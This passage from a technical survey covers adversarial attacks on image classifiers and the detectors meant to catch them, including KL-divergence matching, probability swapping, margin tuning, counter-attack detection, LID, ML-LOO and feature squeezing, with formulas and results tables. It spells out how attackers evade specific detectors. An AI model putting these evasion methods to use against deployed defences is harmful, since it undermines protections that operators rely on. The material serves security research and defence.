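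LID had the opposite weakness under the L1 norm, with an AUROC almost 20 points lower against KL than against Gini impurity. No single objective was therefore the hardest for every detector, and a detector's score against one objective is a poor predictor of its score against the others. The same paper shows this in a small demonstration with two overlapping clouds of points in a plane. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks dropped from 71% to 62% accuracy when the attacks switched to Gini impurity, and one trained on Gini attacks dropped from 87% to 63% when they switched to cross-entropy.

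The AUROCs cover only attacks that fooled the classifier. At the largest L1 limit, cross-entropy succeeded on 95% of images, Gini impurity on 70%, KL on 62% and Fisher-Rao on 54%. KL and Fisher-Rao both measure distance from the clean output, so their gradients are zero at the original image, which may be part of the reason they succeeded least often. Dropping failed attacks also produces an odd result for feature squeezing, whose worst-case AUROC under L1 (75.4%) was higher than its AUROC against Gini impurity alone (73.5%). An image that resists one objective is left out of that objective's score, but it counts as detected in the combined score if the detector catches every attack that did fool the classifier.

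None of these attackers knew which detector they faced, so the attacks were oblivious in the terms used here. Granese and colleagues leave the fully informed attacker to future work. The Gini attack got past feature squeezing without targeting it, and an attacker who knew the detector could probably lower the scores further.

### Why an attack cannot copy the clean output

An attacker who minimises KL divergence must first choose a reference distribution. If the reference is the original image's output, an exact match would restore the correct label, so the attacker has to get as close as possible while still changing the label.

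The figures that follow are arithmetic on the invented example, not measurements. At the point where the label changes, A and B have equal probabilities. Among such outputs, the closest to the clean one leaves C at 0.02 and splits the other 0.98 evenly, which gives (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Its divergence from the clean output is

$$0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.49} + 0.08 \ln\frac{0.08}{0.49} \approx 0.40$$

For any clean output with largest probability $q_1$ and runner-up $q_2$, the same reasoning gives a minimum of

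$$q_1 \ln\frac{q_1}{m} + q_2 \ln\frac{q_2}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{q_1+q_2}{2}$$

This never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however confident the clean prediction was.

The result is close to the clean output in KL divergence, but its confidence is only 0.49, so a detector that flags low confidence would probably reject it. The attacker could instead swap the probabilities of A and B. That keeps the confidence at 0.90, but the output is 1.98 nats from the clean one, about five times as far.

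| Output (A, B, C) | Confidence | KL from the clean output of A | KL from a typical output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.90 | 0 | 1.98 |
| At the label change, (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A and B swapped, (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) | 0.90 | 1.98 | 0 |
| After many steps of PGD | 0.9999994 | 13.4 | 1.12 |

Staying close to the clean output and matching its confidence are therefore different goals, and a detector given only the attacked image cannot check how close its output is to the clean one. The last column is more useful to an attacker. Every output within 0.40 nats of the typical B output is labelled B, so minimising the divergence from that typical output can both fool the classifier and make the result look normal.

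### Swapping two probabilities

Malinin and Gales (2018) tested this attack on real classifiers in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker starts with the classifier's output on the clean input and swaps the probabilities of the predicted class and the target class, which was the second most likely class. The attacker then minimises the KL divergence between the classifier's output on the adversarial input and the swapped distribution.

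The detector for an ordinary network flagged outputs with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined as $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Entropy does not depend on which class has which probability, so a perfect swap leaves it unchanged. In the running example, entropy is 0.38 nats before and after the swap, compared with 0.78 at the point where the label changes.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack always evaded this detector and almost always reached the target class. However, the experiment allowed large perturbations. The L-infinity limit was 40, apparently out of 255 brightness levels, which would be five times the common limit of 8/255.

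In a second paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019), the same attack lowered the AUROC of standard networks to 50% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. An AUROC of 50% is better for an attacker than one near zero. If an attack makes the network overconfident, the defender can reverse the rule and flag inputs whose entropy is too low, or too far from normal in either direction. Malinin and Gales suggest both remedies, but neither helps when the adversarial examples have the same entropy as normal images.

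Attackers without access to the network did much worse. In the 2018 experiments, swapped outputs optimised on one network failed against another trained from a different random start, and every detector tested could recognise them. This fits the earlier evidence that examples needed a large surplus margin to fool a second network reliably, because an output that imitates a normal one has no such surplus.

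### The level of the logits

KL divergence between softmax outputs stays the same when every logit rises by 10, because softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits. A detector that uses raw logits, such as one based on energy, could still detect the shift. The gradient cannot correct it, because the values $p_k - q_k$ always sum to zero and so never push all the logits up or down together. Changing the pixels affects every logit, though, so the overall level can drift during the attack without affecting the divergence.

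The Prior Networks in the two papers by Malinin and Gales were designed to use this information. A Prior Network uses its logits to set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible softmax outputs. Each class has a concentration $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, and the sum of the concentrations, called the precision, measures how certain the network is about the softmax output itself. In the running example the concentrations are 45.2, 4.0 and 1.0, and the precision is 50.2. Adding 10 to every logit raises the precision to about 1.1 million.

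Against Prior Networks, the 2018 attack swapped two concentration parameters and minimised the KL divergence between whole Dirichlet distributions. This constrains the overall level of the logits as well as the differences between them. The attack reached the target class only 45% of the time on a standard Prior Network and 40% on one trained with adversarial examples, and it lowered the detectors' AUROC by only about ten points. Malinin and Gales concluded that adversarial attacks are not a great security concern when suitable uncertainty measures are used.

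That conclusion was too optimistic. In 2019, Malinin and Gales found that the Dirichlet objective was harder to optimise and gave weaker attacks than the plain softmax version, so they used the softmax version for their main tests. Part of the resistance they measured in 2018 may therefore have come from a poor attack objective. They scored the new tests by a joint success rate, the share of attacks that both reach the target class and pass the detector, at the threshold where this share equals the false positive rate. An attack that always reaches the target class and that the detector cannot tell from normal inputs scores 0.5. On CIFAR-10, attacks reached 0.5 against all the other networks, but 0.25 against adversarially trained Prior Networks after 1,000 steps. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales claim only that attacks on such networks require much more computation,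 which the results support better than the earlier conclusion.

KL divergence is also insensitive to the logits of unlikely classes. Suppose an attacked image matches the typical B output except that C's logit is 4.6 too low, which makes C's probability about a hundred times too small. The divergence is only 0.07 nats, and the gradient on C's logit is about 0.02. If a classifier gives B a probability of 0.9999, the other classes share 0.0001, and KL divergence barely constrains their logits. An attacker facing a detector that examines all the logits would do better to match them directly.

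### Using the class average as the reference

A swapped output is a normal output for A with the two labels exchanged, so it may not be normal for B. The detector described earlier checks for this by comparing an output with the average for its predicted class. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) proposed this detector in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* and set a separate threshold for each class, at the mean divergence of that class's training images plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

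How many attacks the detector catches depends on how widely the outputs for normal images vary. If the average probabilities of A, B and C for normal images of B are (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), and an attack ends at (0.02, 0.90, 0.08), with the values for A and C swapped, the divergence is only 0.08 nats. The detector would flag this attack only if most normal images of B diverged less than that from their average.

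The rule also gives a white-box attacker a reference to imitate, the average for the target class, since minimising the divergence from it minimises exactly what the detector measures. Tramèr and colleagues found, however, that minimising the divergence directly took a lot of computation and failed. They defeated the detector with feature matching, in which the attacker imitates the internal values that the classifier computes for a normal image of another class.

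The failure may be due more to the classifier than to KL divergence. This classifier combines three networks and samples random values every time it runs. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unaltered image, the classifier misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. An optimiser would get a noisy estimate of the divergence at each step, and averaging many runs would take more computation.

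### Keeping the divergence within a normal range

An attacker can also aim for a nonzero KL divergence. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) considers a detector that measures the KL divergence of an output from the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. This equals $\ln K$ minus the output's entropy, so it is high for confident outputs. Attacks that stop at about 50% confidence are easy to spot because their divergence is too low.

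To test whether an attacker could avoid this, they measured the divergence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and required the adversarial image's divergence to stay within $r$ of the average. The loss included logarithmic barriers that rise towards infinity as the divergence approaches either end of the permitted range. They allowed the attack 1,000 steps. The table gives $r$ in standard deviations of the divergence on normal images.

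| Permitted distance $r$ | Mean L2 perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.43 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.38 | 83% |
| 1/2 | 1.08 | 63% |
| 1/4 | 2.82 | 70% |

Most attacks still succeeded, but the perturbations were between 2.5 and 6.6 times as large. Their size doesn't rise steadily as the range narrows, perhaps because each row averages over a different set of successful images. Hendrycks and Gimpel concede that an attacker can bypass the softmax detector, but they value it because it forces the attacker to make more visible changes.

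The barriers may have made the attack harder than necessary. With ten classes, an output in which the top two classes tie has a divergence from uniform of at most $\ln 10 - \ln 2 \approx 1.61$, while an image with 95% confidence has at least 1.99. If the permitted range lies above 1.61, an attack that moves gradually from one class to the other is blocked at the decision boundary and can cross it only in a single large step. A swapped reference avoids this problem because the divergence from it keeps falling as the attack proceeds. In the running example, it falls from 1.98 to 0.40 at the boundary and then to zero. The larger perturbations may therefore be partly due to the barriers, and not only to the requirement that the output look normal.

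There seem to be few published attacks that minimise or constrain KL divergence to avoid detection, and the ones described here date from 2016 to 2020. Defenders still use the measure. *KoALA* (2025) presents a detector based on KL divergence and the L0 norm, and proves a condition that any successful attack on the detector's KL component must satisfy.

### Matching the frequencies of predicted classes

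All of these attacks try to make the output for one image look normal. A defender can also count how often each class is predicted over time. Ordinary attacks can distort these counts because they send many inputs to the same few classes. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) shows how an attacker can preserve these counts.

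If a classifier receives equal numbers of inputs from classes A, B and C, an attacker can perturb them so that it labels every A as B, every B as C and every C as A. Every prediction is then wrong, but each class still makes up a third of the predictions, so the KL divergence between the predicted class frequencies before and after the attack is zero. In practice, some inputs cannot reach their assigned class within the perturbation limit.

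Vadillo and colleagues therefore choose the target at random, using a table of probabilities $t_{ij}$ for sending an input of class $i$ to class $j$. If class $i$ normally has frequency $P_i$ and the attacker wants class $j$ to have frequency $\tilde{P}_j$, the table must satisfy

$$\sum_i P_i\, t_{ij} = \tilde{P}_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, the attacker wants one with small values of $t_{ii}$, because these represent inputs that keep their correct label. The attacker finds this table with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints. When an input cannot reach some classes, the attack rescales the probabilities of those it can reach. The method has four versions, which differ mainly in how much they use measurements of which classes are reachable.

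They tested the method on one-second recordings of spoken commands, with ten word classes plus one for silence and one for unknown words. They built each table from 6,000 recordings and tested it on 6,000 others. When the aim was to reproduce the original frequencies, all four versions fooled the classifier nearly as often as the perturbation limit allowed, and the resulting frequencies stayed very close to the originals. The version that ignored reachability was the least accurate. The match was best at the smallest perturbation limits, but only because many recordings could not be fooled there and kept their own labels.

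This kind of matching hides a series of attacks from someone who monitors only totals. It does not help against a detector that examines inputs one at a time, and Vadillo and colleagues state in a footnote that it does not make individual attacks less detectable. It also matters only when the attacker controls a large share of the inputs, as in their tests, which attacked every recording. In the image service described earlier, with 100 adversarial images among 100,000, sending all 100 to the same class would change that class's frequency by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

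## Detectors that check confidence or distance from the boundary

Attacks that seek the smallest change that fools the classifier stop just past the decision boundary. Some detectors therefore look for low confidence, and others measure the distance to the boundary. Detectors that examine the classifier's internal values also turned out to depend heavily on the margin. An attacker can change all of these measurements by raising $\kappa$, the margin the attack requires, but this requires a larger perturbation.

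### A minimum confidence

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging images whose softmax outputs are too close to uniform. The idea came from their work on images unlike those a classifier was trained on, which tend to get less confident predictions. Their barrier attack got past this test, and they concluded that an attacker can get around any single narrow measure. They recommended combining several detectors so that an image has to pass all of them.

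Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) tested such a combination in *SafetyNet*. Their main detector converts the activation of each unit in a late layer of the classifier to a code with two or four possible values. A support vector machine (SVM) then classifies the input by comparing its pattern of codes with stored examples. They found that adversarial examples the classifier mislabeled with high confidence had more abnormal patterns and were easier to detect. Low-confidence examples, such as those from DeepFool, were harder, so Lu and colleagues added a rule that rejects an input if the second-largest probability divided by the largest exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

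The table shows the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attacks targeted both together. The subnetwork is an older detector, a small neural network that takes the classifier's internal values as input.

| Attack | SVM | SVM with ratio rule | Subnetwork | Subnetwork with ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (few pixels changed) | 19.7% | 9.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
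| L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Fast sign (one large step) | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |

The ratio rule at least halved the attacks' success against the SVM, while rejecting 7.2% of normal images. It made little difference to the L0 and L2 attacks on the subnetwork. Their examples had average confidences of 95.7% and 96.7%, compared with 95.5% for normal images. On ImageNet, the rule cut DeepFool's success against the SVM from 45.3% to 2.3%, but the L0 attack's only from 25.2% to 23.2%. The L0 examples there had an average confidence of 76.8%, close to the 81.6% for normal images. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how confident the classifier is in an attack's examples.

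The attacks do not seem to have taken the ratio rule into account. Of the DeepFool examples made against the subnetwork, 36.8% satisfied the rule. Multiplying this by the original 96.2% success rate gives 35.4%, the figure in the table, as one would expect if Lu and colleagues applied the rule to finished examples.

An attacker who knows the rule can satisfy it through the margin. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator, so for a margin $m$

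$$\frac{p_{\text{second}}}{p_{\text{first}}} = e^{-m}$$

A ratio of at most 0.25 is therefore equivalent to a margin of at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for any number of classes. The ImageNet threshold corresponds to a margin of 0.69. A Carlini-Wagner attack that reaches $\kappa = 1.4$ passes the CIFAR-10 rule by construction. In the simplified linear case, the perturbation for an image with an initial margin of 2.42 grows by about 58%.

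Such an attack would still have to pass the SVM, which Lu and colleagues expect to become more effective as confidence rises. However, the SVM is strong partly because it hides gradients. Its codes change in jumps, and its score is nearly flat unless a pattern is close to a stored example. Lu and colleagues smoothed both in some of their attacks, but acknowledge that smoothing can approximate the detector badly. The examples that passed may have had low confidence partly because the optimisation was hard.

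### Adding a maximum

A minimum confidence does not stop attacks that overshoot. In the running example, an image with a confidence of 0.9999994 after many steps of PGD passes any minimum a defender could reasonably set. The defender may also want a maximum, like the upper limit on logits that Ozbulak and colleagues proposed.

A maximum on confidence is hard to set because many normal images have a confidence close to one. If normal margins run up to 20, the limit has to be around 0.999999998, so it is better to limit the margin or the logits. Even then, the maximum mainly catches attackers who are careless about the margin. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally produces a margin near $\kappa$, and the attacker can choose a $\kappa$ inside the permitted range. Narrowing the range hurts the defender more than the attacker. A detector that accepts only the middle 90% of normal margins flags one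 normal image in ten, while an attacker who aims for the median still passes.

Confidence thresholds can be more useful if the defender also trains the classifier to be less confident on inputs far from the training data. With an ordinary classifier, a defender who wants to catch minimal attacks might do better to measure how much the image itself must change to cross the decision boundary.

### Detecting an attack with a second attack

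Counter-attack detection attacks every incoming image and records how large a perturbation it takes to change the label. A normal image usually needs a measurable change, while an image that a minimal attack has just pushed across the boundary needs almost none. Earlier researchers had tried this idea experimentally. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) added a proof in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* for the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$.

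The proof covers networks whose logits are piecewise linear functions of the pixels, such as those with ReLU units. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty on perturbation size moves the image back toward the original as soon as the label changes, so a successful attack converges to a point on the boundary.

Suppose the attacker stops within $\varepsilon$ of that point. Rottmann and colleagues show that a counter-attack starting where the attacker stopped stays within $3\varepsilon$ of the same point if its steps are small enough and its label term has enough weight. The counter-attack's perturbation is therefore at most $4\varepsilon$, and this bound shrinks towards zero the longer the first attack runs. Normal images stay at a positive distance from the boundary, so a more thorough minimisation makes the attack easier to detect, and the detector's AUROC approaches 100%.

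When the attack and the counter-attack were both L2 attacks with 1,000 iterations, the AUROC was 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, the CIFAR-10 detector caught 96.1% of 5,000 adversarial images and flagged 3.8% of 5,000 normal ones. The counter-attack also returned 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the ImageNet images to their original class, so it could help recover the right label. However, the defender has to run a full attack on every input.

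A larger margin removes the step on which the proof depends. With $\kappa > 0$, the first attack converges to points where the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, and these lie some way beyond the boundary. In the simplified linear case, where a perturbation of size $r$ changes the gap between two logits by $g r$, the counter-attack needs these perturbations:

$$r_{\text{normal}} = \frac{m_0}{g}, \qquad r_{\text{adversarial}} = \frac{\kappa}{g}$$

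If $\kappa$ equals the margin $m_0$ of a normal image, the two distances are the same, and the detector can't tell the images apart. In the running example, this requires $\kappa = 2.42$ and a perturbation twice as large as the first attack's. Evasion may be harder on real classifiers because the wrong class may occupy only a narrow region around the adversarial image, and another boundary could then be closer than the formula implies.

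Rottmann and colleagues did not test this. They set the software's confidence parameter, $\kappa$, to zero to match their theory and left its effect to future work. They expected the attack's efficiency to still leave a noticeable trace. That could be true if the defender knows $\kappa$, because all the finished examples would have nearly the same margin. An attacker who draws a different $\kappa$ for each image would remove that regularity. They do not claim that the detector is impossible to bypass.

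### The study of ten detectors

Other detectors check the classifier's internal values, on the assumption that an image of A misclassified as B will produce different internal values from real images of B, even if its output looks right. Carlini and Wagner tested several of them in their 2017 study of ten detectors from seven papers. Six of the ten did much worse than their developers had reported, even against attacks that ignored the detector. Against white-box attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

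Some of the original results came from quirks of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images contain unusual amounts of certain minor components, directions along which normal images hardly vary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the border pixels, which are almost always black in normal images but slightly lighter in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference. This weakens the case for combining detectors, because a detector that responds only to a quirk of one dataset adds nothing on another.

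Two of the ten detectors came from Feinman and colleagues. Kernel density estimation compares an image with the training images $X_t$ of its predicted class $t$, using the values $h$ in the classifier's last hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The density is high when many of those training images have similar internal values, and $\sigma$ controls how similar they have to be. The detector flags images with low density. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an oblivious attack, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals.

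On MNIST, kernel density did detect the oblivious attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a second term to the loss:

$$\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

The attack sets $\tau$ to the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ on the training images, so the loss term reaches zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of them. Like the margin loss with a moderate $\kappa$, the term pushes the image to a normal value and then stops. The attack succeeded, but the mean L2 perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. The attacker needed little information about the detector, since the attack still worked, with equal distortion, when the attacker estimated densities from 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%.

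Feinman and colleagues' other detector, described earlier, switches off random units. It caught 75% of oblivious Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first added the detector's score to their loss, but it still caught 60% of the resulting examples. They blamed the softmax outputs in the score, which cause the same trouble with the weight $c$ as the probability losses described earlier. They then changed the objective so that several fixed random versions of the network would all output the target label. If every version outputs the same label, the predictions are likely to vary little.

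Carlini and Wagner did not vary the margin $\kappa$ in their kernel density test, so the test shows what happens when an attacker targets the density directly, but not how the margin alone affects the detector. Later experiments varied the margin systematically.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality at different margins

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how an image's nearest neighbours are spread out around it in one layer of the network. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

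$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 for three at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. The estimate rises when all the neighbours are about equally far away, as they tend to be in a space with many dimensions. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed a detector that uses LID estimates from every layer, and they trained it on Carlini-Wagner examples with $\kappa = 0$.

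High-confidence examples soon got past that detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, asked whether better training data would fix the problem. They trained one detector for each value of $\kappa$ and tested it on examples with the same $\kappa$, which favours the defender. They also trained detectors on a mixture of all five values. The table gives AUROCs for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the share of attacks detected in brackets.

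| $\kappa$ | CIFAR-10, same $\kappa$ | CIFAR-10, mixture | MNIST, same $\kappa$ | MNIST, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% (89.2%) | 84.2% (44.6%) | 89.2% (58.6%) | 82.8% (44.8%) |
| 10 | 93.9% (65.4%) | 83.2% (43.1%) | 86.0% (53.8%) | 82.3% (44.8%) |
| 20 | 83.2% (43.2%) | 82.2% (42.7%) | 78.6% (36.8%) | 76.2% (31.1%) |
| 30 | 82.9% (43.3%) | 82.0% (43.7%) | 77.8% (31.5%) | 75.1% (31.9%) |
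| 40 | 82.9% (40.4%) | 82.1% (41.7%) | 81.9% (48.9%) | 77.6% (39.2%) |

On CIFAR-10, the detector that Lu, Chen and Yu trained and tested at $\kappa = 0$ was nearly perfect by AUROC, but the one they trained and tested at $\kappa = 20$ missed more than half of the attacks. Training the detector on a mixture of $\kappa$ values made it worse, even with five times as many adversarial examples. Most of the drop in AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at $\kappa = 0$ and 10, and at higher values it was only about one point. The signal that identifies low-confidence adversarial examples apparently doesn't carry over to higher-confidence ones, so a detector trained on both loses it.

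Lu, Chen and Yu also tried EAD, which is related to the Carlini-Wagner attack but adds a penalty on the L1 norm. With no added margin ($\kappa = 0$), one version of EAD lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 82.2%, although they had trained the detector on EAD examples.

They also tested examples made on a different network and concluded that LID was ineffective against these too. The evidence for this is stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With Carlini-Wagner examples at $\kappa = 40$, subtracting the detected and the correctly classified images leaves 61% on MNIST that fooled the second network and passed the detector, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. The detector flagged only 18% of the CIFAR-10 examples, but the second network would have classified 84% of the examples correctly without a detector.

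### Mixed-confidence attacks and ML-LOO

If an attacker uses the same $\kappa$ for every image, the defender can look for a fixed margin. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead drew $\kappa$ at random from 1, 3, 5, …, 29 for each image, so that the adversarial examples covered about the same range of confidence as normal images. They measured confidence as $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, because this value still varies noticeably when $p$ is almost 1. For a ten-class classifier with a margin $m$ of 5 or more, this measure lies roughly between $m - 2.2$ and $m$, so the fifteen values of $\kappa$ spread the examples fairly evenly over the scale.

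This attack imitates the usual distribution of the classifier's confidence across many images, but it doesn't match the rest of the logits. The attacker needs to know how confident the classifier normally is and doesn't need any knowledge of the detector.

Yang and colleagues devised the attack to test their own detector. In its basic form, the detector sets each pixel value to zero in turn and records how much the probability $f_c$ of the predicted class $c$ falls:

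$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th value removed. The detector measures the spread of these effects by their interquartile range, which is larger for adversarial examples near the boundary than for normal images.

Softmax probably explains part of that difference. When two classes dominate, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 at a confidence of 0.90, and 0.0000006 at a confidence of 0.9999994. Removing a pixel therefore has a large effect on the probability near the boundary and almost none at high confidence. Yang and colleagues found that the basic detector failed on examples with varied confidence.

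To solve this, they applied the same measurement to units in the middle layers, which do not pass through the softmax. They reasoned that an adversarial image's internal values gradually drift away from those of the original, so the middle layers should still show uncertainty when the output doesn't. A logistic regression, trained on normal and adversarial images, combines the spreads from the units. The full method is called ML-LOO, for multi-layer leave-one-out.

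They compared it with LID, with a detector that combines Feinman and colleagues' density and uncertainty measures, and with a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the internal values are from the average for each class. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier. For the first column, they trained and tested the detectors on ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples, apparently with $\kappa = 0$. For the other columns, they trained every detector on 1,000 mixed-confidence examples.

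| Detector | Ordinary training and test | Mixed training, $\kappa = 0$ | Mixed training, mixed $\kappa$ | Mixed training, $\kappa = 50$ | Mixed attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 82.9% | 17% |
| LID | 99.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 81.6% | 6% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.2% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 96.6% | 14% |
| ML-LOO | 99.5% | 71.1% | 84.0% | 98.8% | 42% |

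Varying the margins of the adversarial examples greatly weakened detection, even though the attack made no attempt to fool the detectors. At a false positive rate of 5%, LID caught 98% of the ordinary examples but only 6% of the mixed ones, about what random guessing would achieve. The examples with $\kappa = 50$ were the easiest for every detector to catch, which agrees with the finding in *SafetyNet* that high confidence brings abnormal internal values. Examples with low or ordinary confidence were difficult to catch. An attacker trying to avoid these detectors should therefore aim for a normal margin rather than the largest possible one.

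The loss at $\kappa = 0$ was much larger than in Lu, Chen and Yu's experiments, where LID still had an AUROC of 84.2% after mixed training. Their mixture included $\kappa = 0$, while the lowest value here was 1. The networks also differed. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

ML-LOO did best in every column, but the paper's claim that it can detect mixed-confidence examples is overstated, since it missed 58% of them at a false positive rate of 5% and 75% at 1%. It did better against PGD examples, whose confidence Yang and colleagues varied by drawing the perturbation limit from 1/255 to 8/255. At a false positive rate of 5%, ML-LOO caught 77% of those examples, compared with 45% for Mahalanobis, 37% for density and uncertainty, and 36% for LID.

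Yang and colleagues report no attack optimised against ML-LOO itself. No later published attack seems to target it either, although this is weak evidence that it would survive one. Yang and colleagues criticise another detector for relying on an extra neural network, which a white-box attacker can fool together with the classifier. The same objection applies to ML-LOO, since an attacker can also compute gradients through its logistic regression and, almost everywhere, through its interquartile range.

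The main obstacle would be computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so computing an exact score requires 3,072 altered copies at every step of the attack. An attacker could try estimating the spread from a random sample of pixels, much as Carlini and Wagner estimated kernel density from 100 training images.

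## Detectors that compare predictions on an input and an altered copy

Some detectors need less computation than ML-LOO. They alter the whole image once or a few times, for example by smoothing it, to try to undo any adversarial perturbation, then check whether the classifier's output changes. To evade them, an attacker needs an image that the classifier still mislabels after the alteration.

### Feature squeezing

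Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing* that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the excess. A squeezer removes some of this detail, so that many slightly different images become identical.

One squeezer reduces the colour depth. To leave $i$ bits per pixel value, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by $2^i - 1$, rounds to the nearest integer and divides by $2^i - 1$. With 3 bits, 0.60 becomes 4.2, then 4, then 0.571. If an attacker raises the pixel by 8/255, to 0.631, the result is still 0.571, so the squeezer has removed the perturbation. But if the pixel starts at 0.63, the same change carries it past a rounding point, and the squeezed value jumps from 0.571 to 0.714. Xu and colleagues settled on 5 bits for colour photographs, which puts the levels 0.032 apart. That is almost exactly 8/255, a common limit on the size of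 perturbations, so rounding erases only perturbations well below the limit.

The other squeezers smooth the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, 2 by 2 pixels in the best detectors. Non-local smoothing finds similar patches across a wider area and averages them. Smoothing and colour reduction suit different attacks. Colour reduction does little against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels drastically, but a median filter is good at removing isolated extreme pixels. On CIFAR-10, median filtering raised the classifier's accuracy on L0 examples from zero to more than 75%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, concluded that no single transformation works against every attack, and trained a neural network to combine the scores from nine transformations.

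A squeezer on its own is easy to fool. If it reduces every pixel to black or white, an attacker can submit an image in which all values are 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey, but the squeezed version can be any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. Feature squeezing therefore compares the classifier's softmax output on the image, $p(x)$, with its output on the squeezed copy, $p(S(x))$. The score is the L1 distance between them:

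$$s(x) = \sum_i \big|\,p_i(x) - p_i(S(x))\,\big|$$

The score ranges from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, for full confidence in two different classes. Suppose an attacked image of A has the output (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), and smoothing the image returns the output to (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). The score is 0.62 + 0.62 + 0 = 1.24. A detector with several squeezers takes the highest score.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using normal images only, so that at most 5% of them exceed it. Against oblivious attacks, which don't take the detector into account, their best combinations caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, each from about 50 test images. The targeted attacks (Carlini-Wagner and JSMA) aimed for the class numbered one higher than the true class.

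| Attack | Mean confidence | Mean L2 size | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign (one large step) | 84.9% | 0.86 | 20.8% |
| BIM | 95.3% | 0.37 | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 73.5% | 0.24 | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 97.9% | 0.29 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 98.2% | 0.45 | 98.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 98.2% | 2.10 | 98.1% |
| JSMA | 43.3% | 4.95 | 83.7% |

The simplest attack, the fast sign method, was the hardest to detect. After median smoothing, the classifier recovered the right label for 87% of the L2 Carlini-Wagner examples, 56% of the BIM examples and 38% of the fast sign examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the perturbation, so its examples have little margin when a filter removes some of it. BIM and the fast sign method do not penalize perturbation size, and nearly half of the BIM examples passed the detector even though they were made without knowledge of it.

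The thresholds also vary widely, from 0.0029 on MNIST to 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet. The example above, with its score of 1.24, would barely exceed the ImageNet threshold. The thresholds are probably higher on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because smoothing damages normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the median filter lowers the classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%, so it must change the label of at least 5.5% of normal images. That exceeds the allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, so the threshold has to be high enough to let some label changes through.

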